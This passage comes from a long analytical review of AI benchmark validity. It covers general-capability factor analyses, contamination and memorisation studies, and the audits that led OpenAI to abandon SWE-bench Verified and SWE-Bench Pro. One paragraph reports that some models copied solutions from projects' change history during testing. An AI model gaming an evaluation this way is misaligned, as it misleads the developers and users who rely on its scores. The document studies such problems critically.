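Ho and colleagues also checked whether models do better on the tests that developers advertise. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. They then made two estimates of each model's capability, one from nine such benchmarks and one from ten others, all created in 2024 or later.

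Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so this difference equals between two and three months of progress. It was not statistically significant, because random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (average p-value 0.22).

This is evidence against heavy tuning to particular tests. It does not rule out task familiarity, which would raise scores on both groups. Developers may also prepare for tests whose results they never publish.

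Deveci and Ataman (2025) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*. They collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported for their own models on 52 benchmarks, and sorted the benchmarks into seven types, such as mathematical reasoning and programming. At least one company's models had scored above 80% on 27 of the benchmarks. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024.

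Deveci and Ataman observe that scores often fall when a new, harder benchmark is introduced, even in a subject where models had been doing well. They conclude that gains are "often specific to individual benchmarks" rather than to the type of reasoning the benchmarks are meant to test. But a harder test would lower scores whether progress was general or narrow, as in the worked example. They acknowledge that greater difficulty could explain the drop, and their method cannot separate this from a failure of earlier gains to carry over to the new benchmark.

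They also observed that when a model improved on one benchmark, it generally improved on others of the same type, which counts against the view that saturation shows only a series of narrow puzzles solved. They describe the study as a qualitative evaluation, and it does not estimate how much of any gain was shared across benchmarks. The study documents how quickly companies move from one benchmark to the next, but it is weak evidence for the narrow-puzzle view.

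### Other reasons for scores to rise together

A common factor in the scores could have a cause other than a common ability, most obviously the passage of time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models had scores on all of five tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond. Among these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

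Release dates alone would produce part of this. A straight-line trend over time accounted for 47% of the variation in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. If the two tests had nothing in common except their trends, their correlation would still be

$$\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72} \approx 0.58$$

Krakauer therefore subtracted the time trend from each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis on the remainders, which show whether a model did better or worse than expected for its date. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Models that did better than expected in one subject tended to do so in the others, so general improvement over the years cannot fully explain the correlations.

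In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) first applied the factor models that psychologists use for human abilities to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. These produced one dominant factor, which seemed mainly to reflect model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Size can differ greatly even among models released in the same month. Psychologists rarely face this problem because no comparable measure of size predicts so much of people's performance.

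Kearns then built an alternative in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared in this version, which fitted the data better by measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on how performance grows with scale.

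The finding weakens the case for calling the first component "reasoning", but it does less damage to the idea that progress is general. If progress is general, a single change such as making a model larger should improve scores in many subjects at once. A sceptic could reply that a larger model can simply learn more separate skills. Scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict that larger models will do better at most things.

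The choice of benchmarks also affects the size of the common factor. Krakauer compares the results with those of an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, and Burnham's analysis gives a third figure.

| Analysis | Data | Share of variation in first component |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham | Benchmarks since 2023, including video, games and computer use | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 benchmarks, 591 models | 66% |
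| Krakauer | 5 text benchmarks, 19 models | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

Krakauer's five tests all consist of self-contained text questions, so a large overlap in scores is unsurprising. Burnham included more varied tasks and found a smaller overlap. The differences therefore do not mean that models were more general in one study than in another. The number of factors is also in dispute. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one.

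Benchmarks are not a random sample of the tasks people might want a model to do. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. They repeated their analysis 100 times, leaving out a random group of benchmarks each time, and got almost the same rate of progress, with a median of 0.54 units a year. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but it might be different for kinds of task that the collection doesn't include.

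Including human scores makes a single ability scale harder to defend. Most people find the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI tests easy but do little better than guess on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can represent both. A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore gives each test-taker four ability scores, roughly for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering tests. It includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the models. The best models score above every human group on scientific knowledge but below the experts on abstract puzzles.

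The four-ability version predicts left-out scores better than the single scale does, but only 6% of the possible scores were available. The calculation produced a single set of abilities only with two added assumptions: that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. The result is good evidence that models and people have different strengths, but models may still differ from one another mainly along one dimension.

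None of these corrections accounts for developers working on many tasks at once. A company with more money, data and staff than its rivals can release a model that beats theirs in every subject in the same month, even if it had to improve each skill separately. Subtracting the time trend or controlling for model size doesn't remove this advantage. The correlations therefore rule out a world in which models' strengths follow no pattern, but they are consistent with both of Burnham's extremes, the deep world and the contingent one.

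### Is the general factor weakening?

If developers were increasingly specialising, the first component should account for less of the variation among newer models. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Share of variation in first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
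| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

With GPQA Diamond added, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. Krakauer suggests that companies had previously taken the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to diverge by adopting new designs, specialised training for code, long chains of reasoning and tools.

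The data suggest a decline but are too thin to establish it. The last figure is based on four models and four benchmarks, too few to run the significance test. Where there were enough data, Krakauer ran the test by shuffling the scores within each benchmark thousands of times. The first component was always larger than expected by chance, but the second never was. So there is no firm evidence that a second general ability has emerged.

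The periods also differ in length. Krakauer argues that release dates cannot explain the fall from 92% to 77%, because models within a six-month period were released at nearly the same time. That holds for the later period, but the earlier one lasted 13 months, and MATH scores were rising by about 34 points a year. General improvement could therefore have inflated the earlier figure more than the later one.

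Saturation could also lower the share without any specialisation. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum on a test, the real differences between their scores shrink, and random error makes up more of the remaining variation. Correlations between tests then fall even if a single ability still drives the scores. Telling this apart from specialisation would require harder benchmarks with more models.

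Krakauer also finds that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks become negative once the first component is removed. Krakauer interprets these as trade-offs, such as knowledge against code, and as further evidence of specialisation. But removing the component would produce most of this pattern even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's five remaining values must add up to roughly zero, and if some are high, others must be low. This alone gives an average correlation between benchmarks of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

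MATH and GPQA Diamond stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). Harder reasoning problems may therefore share something that simpler step-by-step tasks do not. But when calculated within each period, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. Those two periods had only seven models each, so it is hard to know whether the models had changed or the estimates were unreliable.

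### Can progress be called steady?

People who see general progress in benchmark results often say that ability is rising steadily. That claim requires a scale where equal distances represent equal amounts of ability. Epoch AI describes the ECI as such a scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that scores can rank AI models, but no existing measure shows how far apart they are in ability. Someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

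The distances between ECI scores depend on the curve its designers chose. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on the S-shaped curve equals one unit of capability, as does a rise from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the first rise more than three times as large as the second. The two versions accounted for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in the data, so the fit is no reason to prefer one set of distances to the other.

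Lewis grants that changing the curve would only modestly change the overall picture. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so replacing the index with ranks gives a similar graph. But how fast ranks rise depends on how often companies release models. A company could split one large improvement into a hundred small releases, and the ranking would show a sudden burst of progress.

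A similar problem arises because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. If new benchmarks separated models more finely than old ones did, a small gain in ability would raise scores sharply, and slow progress could look fast. The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark to correct for this, but the correction works only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which Lewis considers doubtful.

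Lewis reran the index and found that benchmarks released since 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, on average. Many of the new benchmarks also tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies were releasing models trained for those skills. This could account for some of the acceleration that Epoch infers from the index. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, partly because most of the models tested on older benchmarks score near the maximum, which may be why those benchmarks look less steep.

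The same progress can look very different on different scales. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth on the ECI means exponential growth in time horizon. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all previous progress in AI combined, which Lewis finds implausible.

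Impressions of progress do not provide a better scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 was about 1.0 unit above GPT-4, while GPT-4 was only about 0.6 above GPT-3, yet many people had found the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive. The researchers suggest that the later change was less striking because several notable models came out in between, and that their data on older models were poor. Lewis explains that the distances reflect the method's assumptions and need not match anyone's sense of how much better a model is.

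"Steady" can still mean that successive models keep improving on many kinds of test without long pauses, since that only requires ranking the models. It can also describe growth in a quantity with its own units, such as the length of task a model can complete. The evidence cannot support claims that general ability grows by equal amounts each year, or that its growth is speeding up or slowing down.

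The objection matters less to whether progress is general. Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 depends only on how benchmarks rank the models, so any scale that kept the models in the same order would give the same figure. But the component analyses depend on the distances between scores, so their percentages could change with the scale.

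## Tests with reworded, new or hidden questions

Researchers can test for memorisation by changing or replacing a benchmark's questions while keeping the difficulty the same. They may reword the questions, swap names and numbers, write new questions in the same style, or use questions that appeared only after the model's training ended. A model that had memorised the published answers should do worse on these questions than on the originals. This tests memorisation more directly than correlations between scores, which do not show how a model reached its answers.

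The main difficulty is keeping the questions equally hard, since a harder or faulty rewrite lowers scores even without memorisation.

### Grade-school word problems

GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 set of grade-school word problems, became the usual subject for such tests. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, matched to GSM8K in style, number of steps and size of answers. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

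Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. The models that scored lower could still solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but got more than half of them right.

Leaked questions explain only part of these drops. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K's test questions, which is a sign of having trained on them. Models more likely to generate the text tended to have larger drops, with clear exceptions. One model with a large drop showed little sign of having seen the questions, and the researchers suspect that it learned reasoning specific to GSM8K from synthetic solutions in its training data. The Llemma models, whose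 training data is public, had seen a few of the questions, but their scores barely dropped.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. It also included harder versions. One original problem is to find the cost of a phone call whose price per minute falls after ten minutes, and the hardest version adds a second price cut and a discount on large bills. Another version of the test adds a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average.

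| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o scored the same as before when only the names and numbers were changed, while several small models lost 5 to 8 points. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than their average on the variants, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models took the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would score lower on the variants. Five models are also listed with exactly the same score as their fine-tuned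 versions, so the 25 results are not all independent.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and colleagues object that Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact. A model that would get 87% right in the long run can easily score three or four points higher or lower on 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

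The irrelevant details lowered scores far more. Many models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. They may have picked up a habit from school problems, where nearly every number matters, but they were not reciting a memorised answer, because the numbers were new. The researchers report no human scores on this version, so it is unclear how many pupils would make the same mistake.

The post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* complains that people still commonly cite these 2024 results. Even in the original data, the strongest model, o1-preview, handled the added conditions almost perfectly, and irrelevant details lowered its accuracy much less than that of the other models.

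Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model, did at least as well on logic puzzles when testers changed their vocabulary. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) used PrOntoQA, a program that generates short puzzles from deliberately false premises, such as that all sheep are cats. They replaced its names and categories with words it does not normally use, for example "angel" for "animal". Gemini scored between 99.3% and 100% on the renamed puzzles, depending on the prompt. With one prompt, its score appeared to rise almost ten points from 89.7%, but the paper's main table gives the original score as 98.7%, so the 89.7% may be a typo.

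Falcon3 10B, a small open model, fell from 99.7% to 93.0% after the same change, which McGinness and Baumgartner treat as a sign of contamination. But Falcon only had to translate the puzzles into formal statements for a separate logic program to solve. PrOntoQA generates its puzzles on demand, so there was no fixed list of answers to memorise. Falcon may have learned PrOntoQA's usual vocabulary, or it may just be worse at translating sentences about unfamiliar categories.

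### When a drop shows memorisation

A drop in score on reworded questions is good evidence of memorisation if test-takers who cannot have seen the originals do not drop as much. Suppose two models score 80% on a benchmark, one trained before it was published and the other after. On a reworded version, the older model scores 75% and the newer one 60%. The rewording probably made the questions about 5 points harder, and the other 15 points of the newer model's drop may be due to its having seen the originals. Someone who tested only the newer model would attribute all 20 points to memorisation.

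Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with people and with two models trained before GSM8K came out. The models did about equally well on both sets, but this is a weak check because such old models could solve very few of the problems. Many later studies lack this comparison, and some of their changes clearly make the questions harder.

Typing errors made by swapping letters in 100 GSM8K problems cut GPT-4o's score from 90% to 70% in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). The paper attributes the drop to damaged input, because misspellings break up the familiar chunks of text that a model reads. *GSM-Symbolic* supports that explanation, since changing the numbers in problems made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score. If the model had been relying on memorised answers, new numbers should have lowered its score at least as much as typing errors did.

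Some altered questions are also faulty. *LANTERN* (2026), which tests models on damaged versions of several benchmarks, includes a question whose typing errors turn "bad" into "baf" and "when" into "which". A reader can tell that "baf" means "bad", but "which" is a real word, and the sentence no longer makes sense with it in place of "when".

GPQA is harder to alter than GSM8K. In the question about two quantum states described earlier, changing a lifetime could change which energy difference is correct, so a specialist would have to rework the options. Researchers have therefore mostly changed the wording or the options. *LANTERN* includes a version called "none correct", which removes the right option. This can expose a model that picks whichever option looks most plausible, but it also changes the task, because the model must reject every option instead of choosing the best one.

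*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, describes a small test of reworded GPQA questions. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions, and the researchers checked that the new versions were clear and kept all the relevant information. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were notably sensitive to phrasing. However, each scored only 47% on the original questions, and an uncertain model may change its answer for many reasons, so the result is weak evidence about the reasoning models that now score above 90%.

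### Did models memorise MMLU?

MMLU is an older multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to electrical engineering. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reported in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* that six models showed signs of memorisation on an average of 72.5% of the MMLU questions sampled, but their method does not support that figure.

They took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and gave each model two tasks. In one, they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked it to write the hidden one. In the other, they blanked out the longest word in the question and asked the model to supply it. They counted a question as memorised if the model reproduced the exact missing word or at least half of the hidden option.

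A model can often fill in a missing answer option or a missing word without having seen the question before. If three of the four options are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", the fourth is easy to guess. Filling in a missing word from its context is close to what language models learn in training. Reddy M and Karmakar compare their word results with a chance rate of 0.002%, which is roughly what a model would score by picking words at random. Any competent guesser would score far higher.

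On average, the models supplied the exact missing word in 47% of the MMLU questions. The study does not include a fair comparison, which would use newly written questions of the same kind. If the models also supplied the exact word in 45% of those, memorisation would explain almost none of the MMLU result.

DeepSeek-R1 reproduced at least half of the hidden option 77% of the time, more than any other model, yet it never got an option or a missing word exactly right. Reddy M and Karmakar call this "distributed memorization", but it could also happen if R1 surrounded its answers with long explanations that shared words with the hidden option without matching it. R1 scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions in their study, close to the 25% expected from guessing, whereas DeepSeek reported about 91%. This gap suggests that the test program misread R1's answers.

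Their web search gives a more cautious estimate of how many questions had leaked. They found a substantial part of the text online, together with the right answer, for 13.8% of the questions. A developer could have collected these questions, but the search does not show that any model learned them. They estimate that leaks raised scores by 3 to 5 points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of leaked questions and a fixed 0.4, without measuring the effect.

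GPT-4o also rewrote 100 questions for the paper. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on reworded versions, and to 54.5% on versions that described people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Indirect descriptions add a step, so part of the drop on those versions is probably because the questions were harder. GPT-4o gained 9 points on the versions it had reworded, while Llama 3.3 lost 14. The average drop on the indirect versions is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by model gives 7.0 points and its breakdown by subject gives 11.5.

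### How much leaked questions raise scores

Measuring the effect of leaked questions requires knowing exactly what a model trained on. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own small models, the largest with 344 million parameters. The training text included between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which contains 5,000 competition math problems with their solutions.

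Ten copies or fewer made almost no difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores of even heavily contaminated models fell back to roughly zero. The models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to slightly different problems.

The recitation was also easily disrupted. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, and raising that randomness from zero to a common setting cut the score of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones, and more training on fresh text weakened the effect.

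However, even one copy made the official solutions easier for almost all the models to predict than unlimited training on clean text would have, according to the researchers' extrapolation. A model can therefore show clear signs of having seen a test without scoring higher on it.

The threshold of 100 copies probably does not apply to leading models. In the largest model in the study, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, a far larger share than they would in the trillions of words used to train a commercial model. But larger models also gained more from the same number of copies. These small models could also do almost no mathematics, so they could use a leaked solution only by reciting it. A more capable model might use a half-remembered solution as a hint.

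Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two sets of short programming problems. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Leaks could explain these gaps, but problems with many near copies online may also be common exercises that are easier for everyone.

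### Mathematical olympiads as fresh tests

The organisers of yearly competitions write new problems and keep them secret until the day of the contest, so a model whose training ended earlier cannot have memorised the answers. The difficulty varies from year to year, which makes small changes in scores hard to interpret.

In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release, and experts graded the full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model scored below 5%. Some of these models did very well in competitions that ask only for a final number. Their skill at finding answers apparently carried over poorly to writing proofs, as we would expect if benchmark saturation reflects a series of narrow puzzles solved.

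Four months later, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, which is gold-medal level. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100% on that year's IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score, according to NDTV.

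Memorised answers cannot explain these results, but training on similar problems may have contributed a great deal. Developers had decades of past olympiad problems to train on, and they knew from the poor USAMO results that their models needed to get better at proofs. The jump from below 5% to gold overstates how quickly any one model improved, because the USAMO study tested publicly available models and the gold-level results came from experimental ones.

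Problems from past olympiads are a poorer test because developers often include them in training data. Even so, rewording them may make little difference. In *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark adapted from competition problems, 12 models scored about the same after GPT-4o rephrased the questions. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 4 points lower, but with 12 models, chance alone would produce at least one such result nearly half the time. *MathConstruct* had already modified the problems before this comparison, so they contained less of the original wording that a model could have memorised.

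### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug description and the project's code, then writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies automatic tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier version.

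OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some tests rejected correct fixes, which makes scores too low. Models had also seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, which can make scores too high.

OpenAI found the faulty tests by auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the program had to read a certain kind of Python annotation, but the tests also required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

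If all 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer could score at most 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and much of that slowdown could have come from the tests rather than the models.

Leaks may have helped models pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, a web framework, had added this setting around version 4.1. Such knowledge is useful to real programmers, but here it revealed part of the answer. If recall explains all 31 successes, recall on these tasks alone added about 6 points to the model's score.

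OpenAI also looked for leaks directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details that the models could only have learned in training. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their official fixes. Gemini did so for one task after receiving only the task's identification number.

These results show that all three models had trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model can retain traces of a test without doing better on it. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. This conclusion is plausible for the last few points, where many of the remaining tasks were faulty, but the audit did not measure the effect of exposure on scores.

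### Why it then gave up SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. It had searched that benchmark for leaks and found fewer and milder cases, and no model had reproduced a complete official fix. But OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation, on 8 July 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

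The reason this time was faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 were broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

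Unsolvable tasks lower scores, but some of the faults OpenAI found raise them. Human reviewers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of all tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents put the share of such tasks at 4.1%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history of changes. Such copying differs from contamination because a model can do it during the test without having seen the answer in training. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's April 2026 launch notes for GPT-5.5 mentioned evidence of memorisation on the public tasks.

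The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the broken tasks cannot account for most of that rise. By the human reviewers' count, 482 of the tasks are sound. The early model solved at most 35% of these, assuming all its successes were on sound tasks. The later model must have solved at least 70% of them, even if it also passed every broken task. The success rate on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled, although copied or memorised solutions may have contributed. Outsiders cannot calculate the exact figures because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task.

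Private questions reduce the risk of leaks, but they do not fix faulty tests, and private benchmarks have saturated about as fast as public ones. Private questions can also still leak, because testers have to send them to a company to test its models. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k and kept a few extra problems back in case the rest leaked.

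## Experiments that train models and measure what carries over

Reworded and hidden questions can expose memorised answers, but they cannot show how much a model gained from training on that type of task. Researchers can measure that gain by training models themselves. If one model outscores another only because it had more training on the type of task being tested, giving both the same training on it should remove the lead.

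Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Their term "training on the test task" refers to task familiarity, which they consider acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Developers can give a model this familiarity without writing practice questions. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of the text for training.

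### The same practice for older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 open models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as chatbots. The researchers split them into models from before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to report choices that favour benchmark tasks. Qwen's developers, for instance, included instructions with answers in the training text, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering.

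Developers may also use more compute (the total number of calculations in training) for newer models, which raises scores by itself. To compare models at equal compute, the researchers fitted this formula:

$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the score from guessing and $C$ is compute. A model scores $r$ until $\log C$ reaches the threshold $c_e$, after which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

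The researchers then fine-tuned every model, training it a little further on a chosen set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. Some older models that had scored at chance level gained more than ten points. Newer models gained much less than the older ones, presumably because they had already been trained on similar examples.

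The result does not depend on the exact dividing date, and it held on MMLU when the researchers gave newer models more favourable training settings than older ones. It is less precise for GSM8K than for MMLU. In a related calculation, the newer models' remaining lead on GSM8K was zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 points for MMLU. The GSM8K data are therefore consistent with a true lead of up to about 6 points, a third of the original.

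They also ran the experiment in reverse, giving practice to copies of the older models. These copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. A program using only compute and scores to tell practised older models from newer ones was right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Exam technique or knowledge?

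Each MMLU question lists four options, and the model answers with a letter. Testers can instead hide the list and check which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran MMLU this way, the gap between newer and older models at equal compute was less than one point.

They then made the opposite change to two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), which normally use the continuation format. In that format, newer models had no significant lead. With lettered options, they led by 12 and 11 points, and practice on multiple-choice questions removed most of that lead. The newer models had apparently become better at choosing between lettered options without knowing more science. If they had memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats.

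Memorisation and familiarity can overlap, though. *Soft contamination* examines one such case, where near-copies of some test questions in the training data may help a model with the rest of the benchmark.

The researchers also tried five harder benchmarks, GPQA among them, using the same practice material.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead at equal compute (points) | Gap after equal practice (points) |
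|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Significant gaps remained only on MMLU-Pro and MATH. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice material did not match these tests well enough. Most of the practice questions had four options, so the models practised answering A to D but not the later letters. On a four-option version of MMLU-Pro, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. For MATH, they suggest that the practice problems contained too little equation formatting, but they report no similar check. Such explanations need testing each time, because any remaining gap could be attributed to practice that was not similar enough to the test.

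The GPQA result is a poor guide to that benchmark's later saturation. The best of these models scored only about 10 points higher than the worst, and all of them scored fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. Practice removed a 1.4-point lead among models that could answer hardly any of the questions, which doesn't show that practice explains the later rise to 96%.

### What the adjustment leaves standing

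These results weaken the case for treating scores from that period as a direct measure of general progress. Much of the apparent gain in capability for the same compute came from training for the tests. The best scores at each level of compute were higher after November 2023 than before, but that improvement shrank to about a sixth of its size once all the models had trained for the tests.

But holding compute fixed leaves out any progress that comes from using more of it. After equal practice, scores still rose steadily with compute, and the formula fitted them more closely than before. The best and worst models were about 48 points apart on MMLU before practice, so the 7-point lead was a small part of the differences between models. On this evidence, developers who trained with more compute got better models, even if they had not become much better at using it.

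Practice also made progress look less sudden. Without it, older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until their training compute reached about 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, and then their scores climbed quickly. After 64,000 practice questions, the climb began at about a twentieth of that compute. Some of the smaller models evidently had relevant knowledge that they could not yet express as a multiple-choice letter. So when scores on a benchmark rise suddenly from chance level, the models may be learning its format, while the underlying ability has grown more gradually.

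The experiment cannot detect a difference in breadth. Suppose a newer model can handle fifty kinds of question without further training, while an older one needs separate training for each. After both are trained on any one kind, they might score the same. The newer model would still be more useful to someone with an unfamiliar request, and closer to what people usually mean by general ability.

### Do rankings agree after equal practice?

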